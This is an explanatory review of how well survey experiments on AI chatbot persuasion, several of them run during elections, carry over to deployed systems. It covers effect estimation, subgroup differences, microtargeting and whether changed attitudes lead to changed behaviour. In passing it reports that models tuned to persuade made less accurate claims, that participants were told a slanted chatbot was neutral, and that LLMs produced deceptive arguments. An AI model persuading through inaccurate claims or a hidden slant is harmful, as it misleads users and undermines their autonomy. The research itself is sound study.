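# External validity of persuasion experiments for measuring influence in deployed systems

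## What persuasion experiments measure and what must carry over

A persuasion experiment tests whether a message changes what people think. Researchers have some participants read a message or talk with someone who argues a case, then compare their opinions with those of participants who did neither. Political scientists and psychologists ran such studies on advertisements, leaflets and canvassers long before chatbots existed. In recent years, many of them have used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, as the persuader. Most of this work consists of survey message experiments, which randomly assign people taking an online survey to a persuasive message or conversation or to a control group.

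Developers, campaigns and governments want to use the results to answer a different question, which is how far AI can sway people in ordinary life. There, people use deployed systems, which are chatbots, feeds, advertising platforms or messaging services in actual use. Nobody pays them for their attention, and they can close the window. Applying survey results to society therefore depends on external validity, the extent to which a causal finding holds for people, settings, treatments and outcomes other than those in the original study.

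### The standard design

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), is one of the largest studies of this kind. In it, 19 LLMs argued with adults in the United Kingdom over 707 political issues. Its procedure is close to the standard one.

Participants came from Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. Each had to pass a short writing test, read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model, and give some personal details. The software then picked one political issue at random. As a baseline measurement, participants rated their agreement with three statements about the issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box.

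The study then randomly assigned participants to three groups. Some talked with an LLM instructed to persuade them of a fixed position, a smaller number read a 200-word message written by an LLM, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. For each person in the conversation group, the study also randomized the model, which of eight rhetorical strategies it followed, and whether it received information about that person. Conversations could last from two to ten turns. Afterwards, everyone answered the same attitude questions again, and the researchers explained what the study had been about.

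Neither the second measurement alone nor a simple before-and-after comparison would be enough. Because people's answers vary from one time to the next, those who give an extreme answer first tend to give a milder one later, whatever happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The other large study of that month, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature*, tested chatbots during election campaigns. In Canada, a chatbot urged supporters of the Liberal leader Mark Carney to vote. Those who had put their chance of voting below 100% beforehand went up by 5.4 points, and those who had started at exactly 100% went down by 1.2. These changes are poor evidence that the chatbot mobilised one group and put off the other, because people who start at 100% cannot go any higher. The difference between Carney supporters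 who had talked to this chatbot and those who had talked to one arguing for his opponent was 0.5 points, too small to tell from zero.

Random assignment solves the problem because it makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the treatment. Random variation in answers, news events and the effect of answering the same question twice affect all groups equally and cancel out in the comparison. The groups may become less alike if people leave the study after assignment, since those who quit a tedious conversation may differ from those who stay. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out across the parts of the UK study, and there were signs that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis assuming that the dropouts had not changed their minds, and the main results held.

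### The average treatment effect

The figure that comes out of this procedure is the average treatment effect: the mean difference in an outcome caused by assignment to the treatment instead of the control. In the usual notation, each person has two possible answers, Y(1) if assigned to the treatment and Y(0) if assigned to the control. The average treatment effect is the mean of the difference across everyone in the study:

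ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Nobody can observe both answers for the same person. Randomisation gets around this, because the control group's mean answer is a fair stand-in for what the treated group would have said without the treatment. The estimate is then a subtraction:

estimated ATE = mean answer in the treatment group − mean answer in the control group

In an invented example, 200 participants rate their support for building more wind farms on the 0–100 scale. The treatment and control groups have 100 people each, and both start at an average of 50. After the conversations, the treatment group averages 61 and the control group 52. The effect is 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points (pp), the unit this literature also uses for shifts on a 0–100 attitude scale. The treatment group's full 11-point rise would overstate the effect, because the control group rose by 2 points without any persuasion.

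A 9-point average effect could mean that all of a hundred people moved by 9 points, or that thirty moved by 30 points and seventy didn't move. It doesn't mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 29 still opposes wind farms. To learn how many people moved, how far, and whether they changed sides, researchers also have to look at the spread of responses.

Both teams refined the subtraction by adjusting for each person's first answer. In the US part of the *Nature* study, preferences before the conversation largely determined preferences after it, and the full statistical model accounted for 94% of the variation in the final answers. Removing so much of the noise let Lin and colleagues estimate a difference of 2.9 points with a margin of error of about 0.9. Without the adjustment, the margin would have been roughly four times as wide, and the same difference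 would have been indistinguishable from zero. These designs can therefore detect very small shifts, so a statistically significant effect may still be small.

### Two studies from December 2025

The UK study consisted of three experiments run from December 2024 to May 2025. They had 76,977 participants in total, but 42,357 separate individuals, because some people took part in more than one experiment. In the main comparison, conversations with the LLMs moved attitudes by an average of 9.4 pp relative to the control group, and by 15.2 pp among people who initially disagreed with the position. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to identify the combinations of LLM, training and instructions predicted to persuade best, and found an effect of 15.9 pp for these.

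Much of the research examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 pp with a static text and by 2.9 pp more in conversation. Instructing models to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp when they were told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 pp. The instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

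Lin and colleagues studied persuasion in real elections. In the United States, 2,306 people recruited through two online panels talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The three-round conversation covered a policy issue or personal quality that the participant had named as most important. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people). A fourth experiment, with 501 participants, concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

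The headline numbers of the two papers look comparable and are not, because they rest on different comparisons.

| Experiment | What the figure compares | Difference on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| UK issues, Hackenburg and colleagues | persuasive conversation against no persuasive conversation | 9.4 |
| US election, Lin and colleagues | pro-Trump chatbot against pro-Harris chatbot | 2.9 |
| Canadian election | pro-Poilievre chatbot against pro-Carney chatbot | 10.0 |
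| Polish election | pro-Nawrocki chatbot against pro-Trzaskowski chatbot | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts, strong opponents | "vote yes" chatbot against a control conversation | 14.8 |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | "vote no" chatbot against a control conversation | −5.6 |
| Massachusetts, everyone else | "vote yes" chatbot against "vote no" chatbot | 22.7 |

The experiments on the three candidate elections had no neutral group. Each figure is the difference between people pushed one way and people pushed the other, so it combines two effects. (The Canadian and Polish figures come from the version in which the chatbot was free to use facts; without facts, the gap shrank by well over half.) Halving the 10.0-point gap gives the effect of one chatbot only if the two effects are equal, and they may not be. In Massachusetts, the control group talked with a chatbot about whether cats are better than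 dogs, so the effects could be measured against no political persuasion. The effect on opponents was more than twice as large as the effect on supporters, though the groups were small, with only 99 strong opponents.

Participants in the UK study reported how much they agreed with statements about policy. Those in the election experiments reported which of two candidates they preferred, how likely they were to vote, and whom they would choose if the election took place that day. Their stated vote choice also shifted. Canadians who had talked with the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who had talked with the rival chatbot. In both studies, part of the shift remained at least a month later in the groups that the researchers contacted again. Neither team observed a vote, a donation or any other act outside the survey. A referee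 raised this point about the *Nature* paper, whose reviews are public under its earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

### The four dimensions of external validity

Randomisation secures internal validity, meaning that the treatment caused the difference among the people in the study. It does not show that the treatment would have the same effect on anyone else. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, a 2023 textbook, whether results extend to a broader population depends on how the participants entered the sample. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, add that researchers must decide which population they mean before the question can be answered. A question about external validity therefore has to specify for whom and for what the result is supposed to hold.

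The classic list of things that can differ comes from Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, who wrote in 1963 of populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables; *External Validity* (2015) quotes their definition. In plainer words these are people, settings, treatments and outcomes. (A more recent scheme, which *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) describes, adds mechanisms and time.)

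Most discussions start with how participants differ from the people who use deployed systems, perhaps because this difference is so visible. Prolific's users are a convenience sample of whoever signed up. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their data to match the UK population in age, sex and education and got practically the same results, which suggests that imbalances in those traits mattered little. Weights cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, however. A referee of the *Nature* paper suggested a likely one, that people who will spend several minutes talking with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than people who would not. The US sample was also unusually committed to voting, with a median stated likelihood of 100%.

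Settings include everything around the message. In a survey, the participant talks only with the chatbot for a few minutes. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, note that participants do not face a large number of contrary messages and are not free to avoid or ignore the source. The political setting matters too. Using much the same method in each country, the same research team found a gap of about 3 points in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland. In their reply to the referees, printed with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that further facts had little effect. They also warn against drawing broad conclusions from US presidential politics. Since the effect differed about threefold between countries in the same kind of survey, it would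 probably also change outside the survey.

"Chatbot" is too broad a description of the treatment, because each experiment tests particular model versions under particular instructions. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and differing only in OpenAI's post-training, differed by 3.5 percentage points in persuasive effect when compared directly. All the models in the UK study date from May 2025 or earlier. Newer tests, such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), with nearly 19,000 conversations, are also limited to the systems and instructions used at the time.

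Participants' beliefs about the persuader are also part of the treatment. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the election study, says participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the study's supplementary material, Lin and colleagues told the US participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only in the debriefing. People might believe that a general-purpose assistant with a hidden slant is neutral, but they are unlikely to believe this of a chatbot on a party's website.

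The last dimension is the outcome measured. Shifts on an attitude scale, in stated votes and in actual votes are different quantities, and the first is only indirect evidence of the third. Even within a survey, the meaning of a point varies along the scale. Another referee noted that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded little, whereas a two-point shift near the middle could change someone's vote.

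### Direction, size and ranking

"Does the result generalise?" can also mean three different things about the effect itself, and the answers may differ.

The weakest claim is that the direction of an effect carries over, so that a chatbot that raises support for a policy in a survey by arguing for it also raises support in ordinary use, even if only slightly. A much stronger claim is that the size carries over too, so that an effect of 9.4 percentage points in the survey would be close to 9.4 points among users of a real product. Estimating how many votes a chatbot could change requires the size, or at least a defensible way to scale the survey result.

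Ranking, the order of treatments by effect, lies between these. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one, or a campaign choosing between two scripts, does not need to know the true effect size as long as the treatment that works better in the survey also works better outside it. Hackenburg and colleagues rely on this for their main conclusions. They cite earlier research in which effects among crowd workers correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples, and argue that relative effects probably generalise even if absolute ones do not.

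The argument is sound for differences between people, but the earlier research compared surveys with other surveys, so it did not test a change of setting. The ranking of treatments stays the same in a new setting if all their effects shrink by roughly the same factor. If every effect were a tenth as large outside the survey, GPT-4o's conversation would fall from about 9.0 pp to 0.9 and its static message from 6.1 to 0.6, and conversation would still rank first. Now suppose instead that a campaign sends each format to a thousand people, that half read the message but only a fifth take part in the conversation, and that the effects on those who do are the same as in the survey. Averaged over everyone contacted, the message moves opinion by about 3.1 pp and the conversation by 1.8, so the ranking reverses even though no individual became easier or harder to persuade. These shares are invented,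 but Hackenburg and colleagues note that long, information-heavy conversations may be both the most persuasive format and the hardest to bring about outside a study.

This kind of risk is smaller for rankings of treatments that require the same effort from people, such as two models behind the same chat window.

### The steps from a survey effect to influence in use

For a deployed system to change what someone does, several things must happen in order. The person must first encounter the message or open the chatbot, then read the message or keep the conversation going. Their attitude must then shift, and the shift must last until it matters, such as on election day. Finally, they must act on the new attitude.

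A survey experiment itself ensures the first two steps. It reaches everyone in the treatment group, and everyone who finishes has engaged at least to the required minimum, an arrangement known as forced exposure. Participants in the UK study went well beyond the two compulsory turns, averaging seven turns and nine minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues took as a sign that they found the discussion engaging. That may be so, but participants had already set aside time for a paid survey, unlike someone using their phone at home in the evening. The experiment measures the third step well, but it covers the fourth only if the researchers contact participants again, and the fifth only if they can observe behaviour.

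Each step also changes who is left for the next one. People who would start a political conversation with a chatbot are self-selected, and they may have firmer opinions than the average survey participant or be more curious. The 9.4 pp average describes people who were randomly assigned to the conversation. The effect could be smaller or larger for people who choose it, and researchers cannot tell which from the standard design.

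Other differences between survey experiments and everyday use could make real-world influence larger than measured. The 9.4 pp effect is an average across strong and weak models and good and bad strategies, and a campaign would pick the good ones. Participants also talked to the chatbot only once or twice, for a few minutes. Someone who consults the same assistant every day gives it far more opportunities to persuade them, and a single survey conversation cannot show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

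## How effects differ between groups of people

An experiment's average effect fails to carry over to another audience when the effect depends on some trait, called a moderator, that is more common among the participants than in that audience. Researchers call the average effect among people who share the trait a subgroup effect. If a message moved everyone by the same amount, researchers could test it on students and apply the average to pensioners.

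A sample can differ from the public and still give an accurate estimate of a message's effect. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website that pays for small online tasks, hold more liberal views than other Americans. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock, 2019) explains that a difference in starting opinions does not by itself bias the estimate, because it cancels out in the comparison with the control group. The estimate is wrong only if MTurk workers also respond differently to the message.

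### From subgroup effects to an audience average

Researchers who know the effect in each group can rebuild the average for another audience. They multiply each group's effect by its share of that audience and add up the results:

effect in the audience = Σ (share of group g in the audience × effect in group g)

Suppose a chatbot that argues for a new railway line moves opponents by 12 percentage points (pp) and supporters by 4 pp. In a survey sample with equal numbers of both, the average effect is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 pp. If the railway campaign then puts the chatbot on its website, where 80% of visitors already support the line, the average effect is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 pp. The effect is 30% smaller because the mix of people changed, even though each group responded as it did in the survey.

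A gap of this size is realistic. In the UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect was 15.2 pp among initial opponents and 9.4 pp overall. If we assume that opponents made up half the sample, the effect among everyone else would have been about 3.6 pp.

Reweighting makes the strong assumption that the groups capture every trait that both changes the effect and differs between the sample and the audience. In the railway example, opponents in the survey have to respond as opponents on the website would. But if people who sign up for paid surveys are unusually willing to listen, opponents in the survey could move by 12 pp while opponents in general move by only 6. The true average on the website would then be 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 pp, but reweighting would still give 5.6 pp. Adding weights for age, sex and education would help only if those traits were correlated with willingness to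 listen.

Coppock illustrates how badly a sample can mislead with an invented population in which the effect depends on an unmeasured trait. The treatment has an average effect of 0.50 in the whole population but backfires in the third that joins the study, where the average is −0.57. No reweighting of the sample can reveal this. Conversely, even a perfectly accurate population average would mislead anyone who wanted to know the effect in that third. This matters for deployed systems because their audience is seldom the whole nation. A national sample is the better guide to national opinion, but the regular users of a chatbot app may have more in common with an online panel.

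### Why subgroup findings are fragile

The formula needs a reliable effect for each group, and most experiments are too small to provide one. The reason is arithmetic. Take N participants, half of them in the treatment group, and let σ be the standard deviation of their answers. The standard error of the overall effect, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from one study to the next, is

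SE(overall) = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now divide the participants into two equal groups, such as men and women. Each has only N/2 people, so the effect within each has a standard error of 2σ/√(N/2), which is √2 times larger. Comparing the two effects combines the errors of both and adds another factor of √2:

SE(difference) = √2 × 2σ/√(N/2) = 4σ/√N

The difference between the groups therefore has twice the standard error of the overall effect. It is usually also smaller than the overall effect. If it is half as large, the researchers are looking for half the signal in twice the noise, and the ratio of signal to noise is a quarter of what it was. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up for this takes 4² = 16 times as many people. An experiment that needs 1,000 participants to detect its main effect needs about 16,000 to detect such a difference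 equally reliably. (A gap as large as the average itself, like 12 against 4, still takes 4,000.)

Small studies thus miss most real differences between groups. They also find false ones, because researchers can divide a sample in many ways. If a message works equally well on everyone and a researcher runs 20 independent subgroup tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statistical corrections reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests increases. In Coppock's new national samples, two of ten comparisons seemed to show that effects varied between people, but neither was significant after correction.

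The answer scale also limits how much some people can move. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by 5 points at most, which researchers call a ceiling effect. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages on four issues. Some of the messages on sanctions against China moved people by 12 percentage points, while those on renewable energy, where support was extremely high from the start, moved them by about 1 point or less.

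When a response scale has a maximum, supporters can seem harder to persuade than opponents even if both respond to a conversation in the same way. Suppose a conversation moves everyone 15% of the way from their current answer to 100, the top of the scale. A person at 20 rises by 12 points and a person at 90 by 1.5. This eightfold gap matters for predicting answers on that scale, and reweighting should account for it, but it is almost no evidence of who is easily persuaded.

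### The case for similar effects

Because false differences arise easily, the best evidence comes from large sets of experiments that all used the same method. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, a nationally representative sample from the polling firm YouGov watched campaign advertisements or, in the control group, a car insurance advertisement.

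The advertisements moved ratings of the candidates by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. Independents were no easier to persuade than partisans, and people in battleground states responded much like people elsewhere. The only clear sign of a match between message and audience was among Democrats, who responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements (0.11 points) than to pro-Republican ones (−0.03). Republicans showed no such pattern.

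The same data show how selective publication could produce false moderators. If journals had published only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen a large backfire in early May, a large success in October and two more backfires that month. Theorists could then have attributed these differences to the content of the advertisements or the state of the race, even though the variation across all 59 experiments was no greater than chance would produce. Complete records help researchers avoid this error. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed one such record, an archive of 146 campaign experiments with over 500,000 respondents.

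The effects were only roughly similar, though. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck estimated that the true effects on vote intention averaged 0.7 points with a standard deviation of about 2, so most would lie between −3.3 and 4.7 points. This supports their main conclusion, that no group or advertisement had a huge effect that the small average concealed. It gives less support for multiplying the average by the size of an audience, since the spread is nearly three times the average. They also left out several plausible moderators, including personality and interest in politics, because measuring them would have required longer surveys.

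Another way to look for moderators is to run the same experiment on different samples. Mullinix and colleagues compared 20 experiments in 2015 and found that effects on MTurk and in national samples correlated at 0.75. Coppock ran 15 replications of 12 studies on subjects such as gun control, immigration and free trade. Across 40 pairs of estimates, the MTurk effects correlated with the original ones at 0.85. Of 25 effects that were significant in the original studies, 18 were significant again on MTurk, and no pair had significant effects in opposite directions. The correlation was only 0.41 in a set of experiments by Krupnikov and Levine, who had picked treatments that they expected to work differently on different groups. This is what one would expect if differences between samples come from moderators and not from online samples as such.

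These correlations would be just as high if every effect on MTurk were double the national one. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, therefore estimated slopes, using 27 pairs of studies with 101,745 responses. A slope of 1 means that an effect on MTurk corresponds to an equally large one in the national sample. For 16 subgroups, defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, the slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.01. All but one were statistically compatible with 1. Fifteen of the 16 were below it, however, which hints that effects on MTurk may be slightly too large. (The subgroups overlap, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.)

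Different samples could give similar results because effects barely vary between people, or because they vary with traits unrelated to joining MTurk. To test which explanation was right, the researchers checked whether the subgroups that responded most in an original study also responded most in its replication. Mostly they didn't, and subgroup effects clustered around each study's average in an order that looked random. The researchers concluded that effects vary little, at least in short survey experiments on Americans. A subgroup ranking from a single ordinary study therefore deserves almost no trust.

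Coppock's simulations suggest that his heterogeneity test, with 500 people per group, had roughly a 60% chance of detecting variation in effects with a standard deviation of 0.1, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. The average effect in these studies was about 0.2, so an even split between people who move by 0.3 and people who move by 0.1, the same three-to-one ratio as in the railway example, would produce that much variation. If such splits were typical, the test should have detected them in about 24 of the 40 MTurk comparisons, but it found variation in only nine. Large differences between groups therefore seem to be the exception in this kind of experiment, though they do occur.

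### Prior attitudes, knowledge and country

The six traits in the 27 pairs of studies don't include people's prior opinion of the message's claim, the moderator that appears most often in research on AI persuasion. As in the UK study, the chatbots in the election experiments appeared more effective with people who opposed the candidate the chatbots supported, according to the press release in Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the effects of deceptive arguments by LLMs depended on people's prior stance, their knowledge of the topic and how much it mattered to them.

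These findings conflict with the advertising research less than they seem to. Ideology only roughly predicts someone's view on a particular railway line, so a study that groups people by ideology can miss differences by prior attitude. Opponents also have more room to move on the scale. Finally, the chatbots had much larger average effects. If opponents respond four times as strongly as everyone else, and each group makes up half the audience, an advertisement with an average effect of 0.7 points produces a gap of less than 1 point, which hardly any study could detect. With an average effect of 9.4 points, the same ratio produces a gap of about 11 points.

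Other subgroup results are mixed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) warned some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, and its effect did not differ significantly by party, trust in AI or self-reported knowledge of the topic. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) compared reactions to political outreach in two countries. In the UK, people further to the left reacted more strongly to whether the outreach was meant to persuade or only to inform. In the US, they reacted more strongly to whether it came from an AI or a human. Political orientation mostly changed the size of these reactions, not their direction. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's advantage held in 45 of 49 subgroups. The direction of an effect seems to generalize across groups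 much more reliably than its size.

Reweighting a US sample could not have predicted the much larger effects that Lin and colleagues found in Canada and Poland than in the US, because the sample contains no Canadian or Polish voters to give more weight to. Matching it to Canada's mix of ages and education levels would have closed the gap only if differences in those traits had caused it. If Lin and colleagues are right that Americans' familiarity with Trump explains the gap, the moderator is prior knowledge, which can change within a country from one election to the next. Effects measured early in an unknown candidate's campaign may therefore be a poor guide to effects in the final weeks, when voters know more about the candidate.

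Variation between studies is also large in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined seven comparisons of AI and human persuaders with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the two did not differ in persuasiveness. About 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. No single factor significantly explained these differences. The AI model, the type of conversation and the subject together explained 82% of the variation, but a statistical model with that many categories can fit 12 estimates closely even if it would predict new ones badly.

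### Targeting as a test of the differences

Political campaigns and advertisers have a practical interest in all this. Microtargeting means using personal data to choose or write a different message for each small group or individual. It pays only if different people respond best to different messages. The gain can be written as

gain = Σ (share of group g × effect of the best message for g) − effect of the best single message for everyone

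Suppose advertisement A moves young people by 6 percentage points (pp) and old people by 2, while advertisement B moves them by 3 and 5. With equal numbers of young and old people, showing either advertisement to everyone gives an average effect of 4 pp. Showing A to the young and B to the old gives 5.5 pp, a gain of 1.5 pp. If B instead moves the young by 5 pp and the old by 1, A is better for both groups and choosing by age gains nothing, even though the young are far easier to persuade. An experiment that finds no benefit from targeting therefore shows that the same messages work best for most people, not that all people are equally persuadable.

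Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured the gain from matching political advertisements to people in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). According to MIT News, they first showed over 23,000 people either video advertisements about a US immigration bill or universal basic income, or only basic information. They trained a model on the responses to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. More than 5,000 new participants then saw the advertisement the model picked for them, the one that had done best overall, a random one or none. Targeting by one trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement, but using up to four traits added no further benefit. The benefit of targeting differed greatly between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind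 of campaign.

Targeting therefore helped in its simplest form, after a pilot study larger than most published persuasion experiments. David Rand, one of the researchers, notes that a platform selling products can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting. Political campaigns rarely get such clear feedback about attitudes or votes.

An LLM can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a fixed set, which removes one obstacle to tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this with 8,587 Americans on Prolific. Participants reported ten traits, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote each person a message of about 200 words that used up to nine of their real traits, false traits, or no traits, depending on their experimental group.

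| Issue | Tailored to real traits | Not tailored | Tailored to false traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Tailored messages were no more persuasive on average than the general message, and on two issues the general message did significantly better. Each additional trait used for tailoring changed the effect, measured against people who read no message, by 0.13 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. People aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people did, but one positive result is weak evidence because the researchers also checked gender, education, party, political engagement and religion.

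Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may have had a crude idea of what each group believes and relied on stereotypes. If the second explanation is right, better models might persuade more effectively by personalising their messages. Teeny and Matz warned against reading the result as proof that AI cannot personalise persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected later experiments to find an advantage from personalisation.

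Later experiments have found at most small gains from personalization. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) reports shifts of 2.5 to 4 pp from AI-written persuasion, with no clear advantage for microtargeted or interactive versions over a single general message. Hackenburg and colleagues tried much more thorough methods in their UK study. They gave models the participant's initial rating and written explanation, trained models on conversations labelled with personal data, and used a separate model to pick the reply that seemed most persuasive for that individual. The average gain was only about 0.4 pp (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method gained more than 1 pp. One reason may be that any chatbot can adapt to what a person says during the conversation, so the experiment measured only the added value of knowing more in advance.

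Results that look more favourable to targeting often measure something else. *Sensed but Not Told* notes that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, but a comparison with humans doesn't isolate the effect of that information. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found a small, consistent advantage for advertisements matched to personality, and estimated that such matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. However, people counted as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the middle of a five-point scale of persuasiveness, which they can do without changing their minds.

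Targeting can also backfire. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes an experiment on climate policy in which messages people were likely to dislike reduced support more than well-matched messages raised it. The matched messages beat a broad appeal only among people who already favoured climate protection. GPT-4's messages based on false traits were likewise about half as effective as its general ones. Participants in these experiments usually report their own traits, but an advertising system often has to guess them, and its mistakes would reduce an already small gain.

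On the other hand, deployed systems may hold months of a person's conversations, far more than ten survey answers. Personalisation could also increase a system's influence without making any one argument more convincing, if people return more often to an assistant they like. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that users preferred the responses of models trained on their preferences. Survey experiments that fix the number of conversations cannot detect an effect on how often people return.

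### People who never join panels

The comparisons between samples all leave out people who don't answer surveys, because the "national" samples, like the MTurk samples, consist of people who agreed to answer them. Hartman and Jessee point out in *Generalizing Experimental Results* that similar results from the two kinds of sample are therefore not evidence about people who never respond, and that even experiments on the best samples could give biased estimates for the population. Response rates had fallen to around 9% by the late 2010s, which Coppock cites as a reason not to treat random national samples as automatically representative.

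With so few respondents, the average effect depends mostly on people the survey did not observe. If a message moves the 9% who respond by 8 pp, the population effect is 0.09 × 8 + 0.91 × x, where x is the effect among everyone else. The population effect is 8 pp if the message moves everyone else just as much, and about 4.4 pp if it moves them half as much. Weighting by age, sex, education and past vote cannot show which is right, because it only gives more influence to some of the people who did respond. People who ignore every survey invitation may also have little patience for a political chatbot, or may simply be busy, and the survey cannot show which because it includes none of them.

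## Whether changed attitudes lead to changed behaviour

Even a survey of exactly the right people would record only what they say. Campaigns and governments usually care about what people do, such as voting, donating or getting vaccinated. Researchers call such an observed action a behavioural outcome, and most of the experiments described so far did not measure one.

The idea that attitudes lead to behaviour combines three claims: people with stronger attitudes act more, a message that changes attitudes also changes behaviour, and, among competing messages, the one that changes attitudes most also changes behaviour most. Anyone who uses a survey to pick the best message, or to rank AI models by their potential influence, relies on the third claim, which can be false even when the first two are true.

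A charity might test two chatbot scripts for a petition. One gives facts about the issue, and the other helps people plan when and how to sign. A control group chats about something else.

| Group | Support the cause | Supporters who sign | Others who sign | Everyone who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40% | 25% | 5% | 13% |
| Facts script | 60% | 30% | 10% | 22% |
| Planning script | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |

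In every row, supporters sign more often than other people. The facts script raises support by 20 percentage points and signing by 9, while the planning script raises support by 10 and signing by 17. A charity that chose between them by measuring support would pick the facts script and get fewer signatures.

The reason is that signing depends on how many people support the cause and on how many of them act. If s is the share of supporters, a the share of supporters who sign and b the share of others who sign, then

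signing rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If a script only created new supporters and left a and b at their control-group values, it would raise signing by the change in s times the gap between a and b. For the facts script, that would be 20 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 4 points. A large change of opinion therefore produces little action if most supporters never act. Only 2 of the planning script's 17 points come from creating supporters, and the rest come from making people more likely to sign.

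### From predicting behaviour to changing it

Doubts that attitudes predict behaviour go back at least to 1934, when the sociologist Richard LaPiere described his travels around the United States with a Chinese couple. Hotels and restaurants had turned them away once in about 250 visits. LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than nine in ten of those that replied said no. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of studies and found that correlations between attitudes and actions were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero.

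Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that many such studies had compared attitudes with actions that did not match them. They held that an attitude predicts an action well only if researchers measure both at the same level of specificity, with the same action, target, context and time. LaPiere had asked in his letter about Chinese guests in general, whereas the hotel clerks had dealt with one couple who arrived with an American professor. Likewise, people's concern about the climate is a weak predictor of whether they will sign a certain petition about banks this week, and their opinion of signing it is a better one.

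Later studies found clearer links between attitudes and behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, pooled meta-analyses of studies that measured attitudes first and behaviour later. On average, later behaviour had a correlation of 0.30 with attitudes (426 studies) and 0.42 with intentions (465 studies). When researchers took past behaviour into account, these figures fell to 0.14 and 0.22. Part of the original correlation was therefore due to past behaviour. For example, people who like exercising were already exercising.

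Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that how well a factor predicts behaviour does not show how much changing that factor would change behaviour. For example, a regular donor may like a charity because they have given to it for years, so persuading a stranger to like it just as much might not lead the stranger to donate.

Researchers can answer this question experimentally by changing people's intentions and then measuring their behaviour. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments in which an intervention had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little more than half as much.

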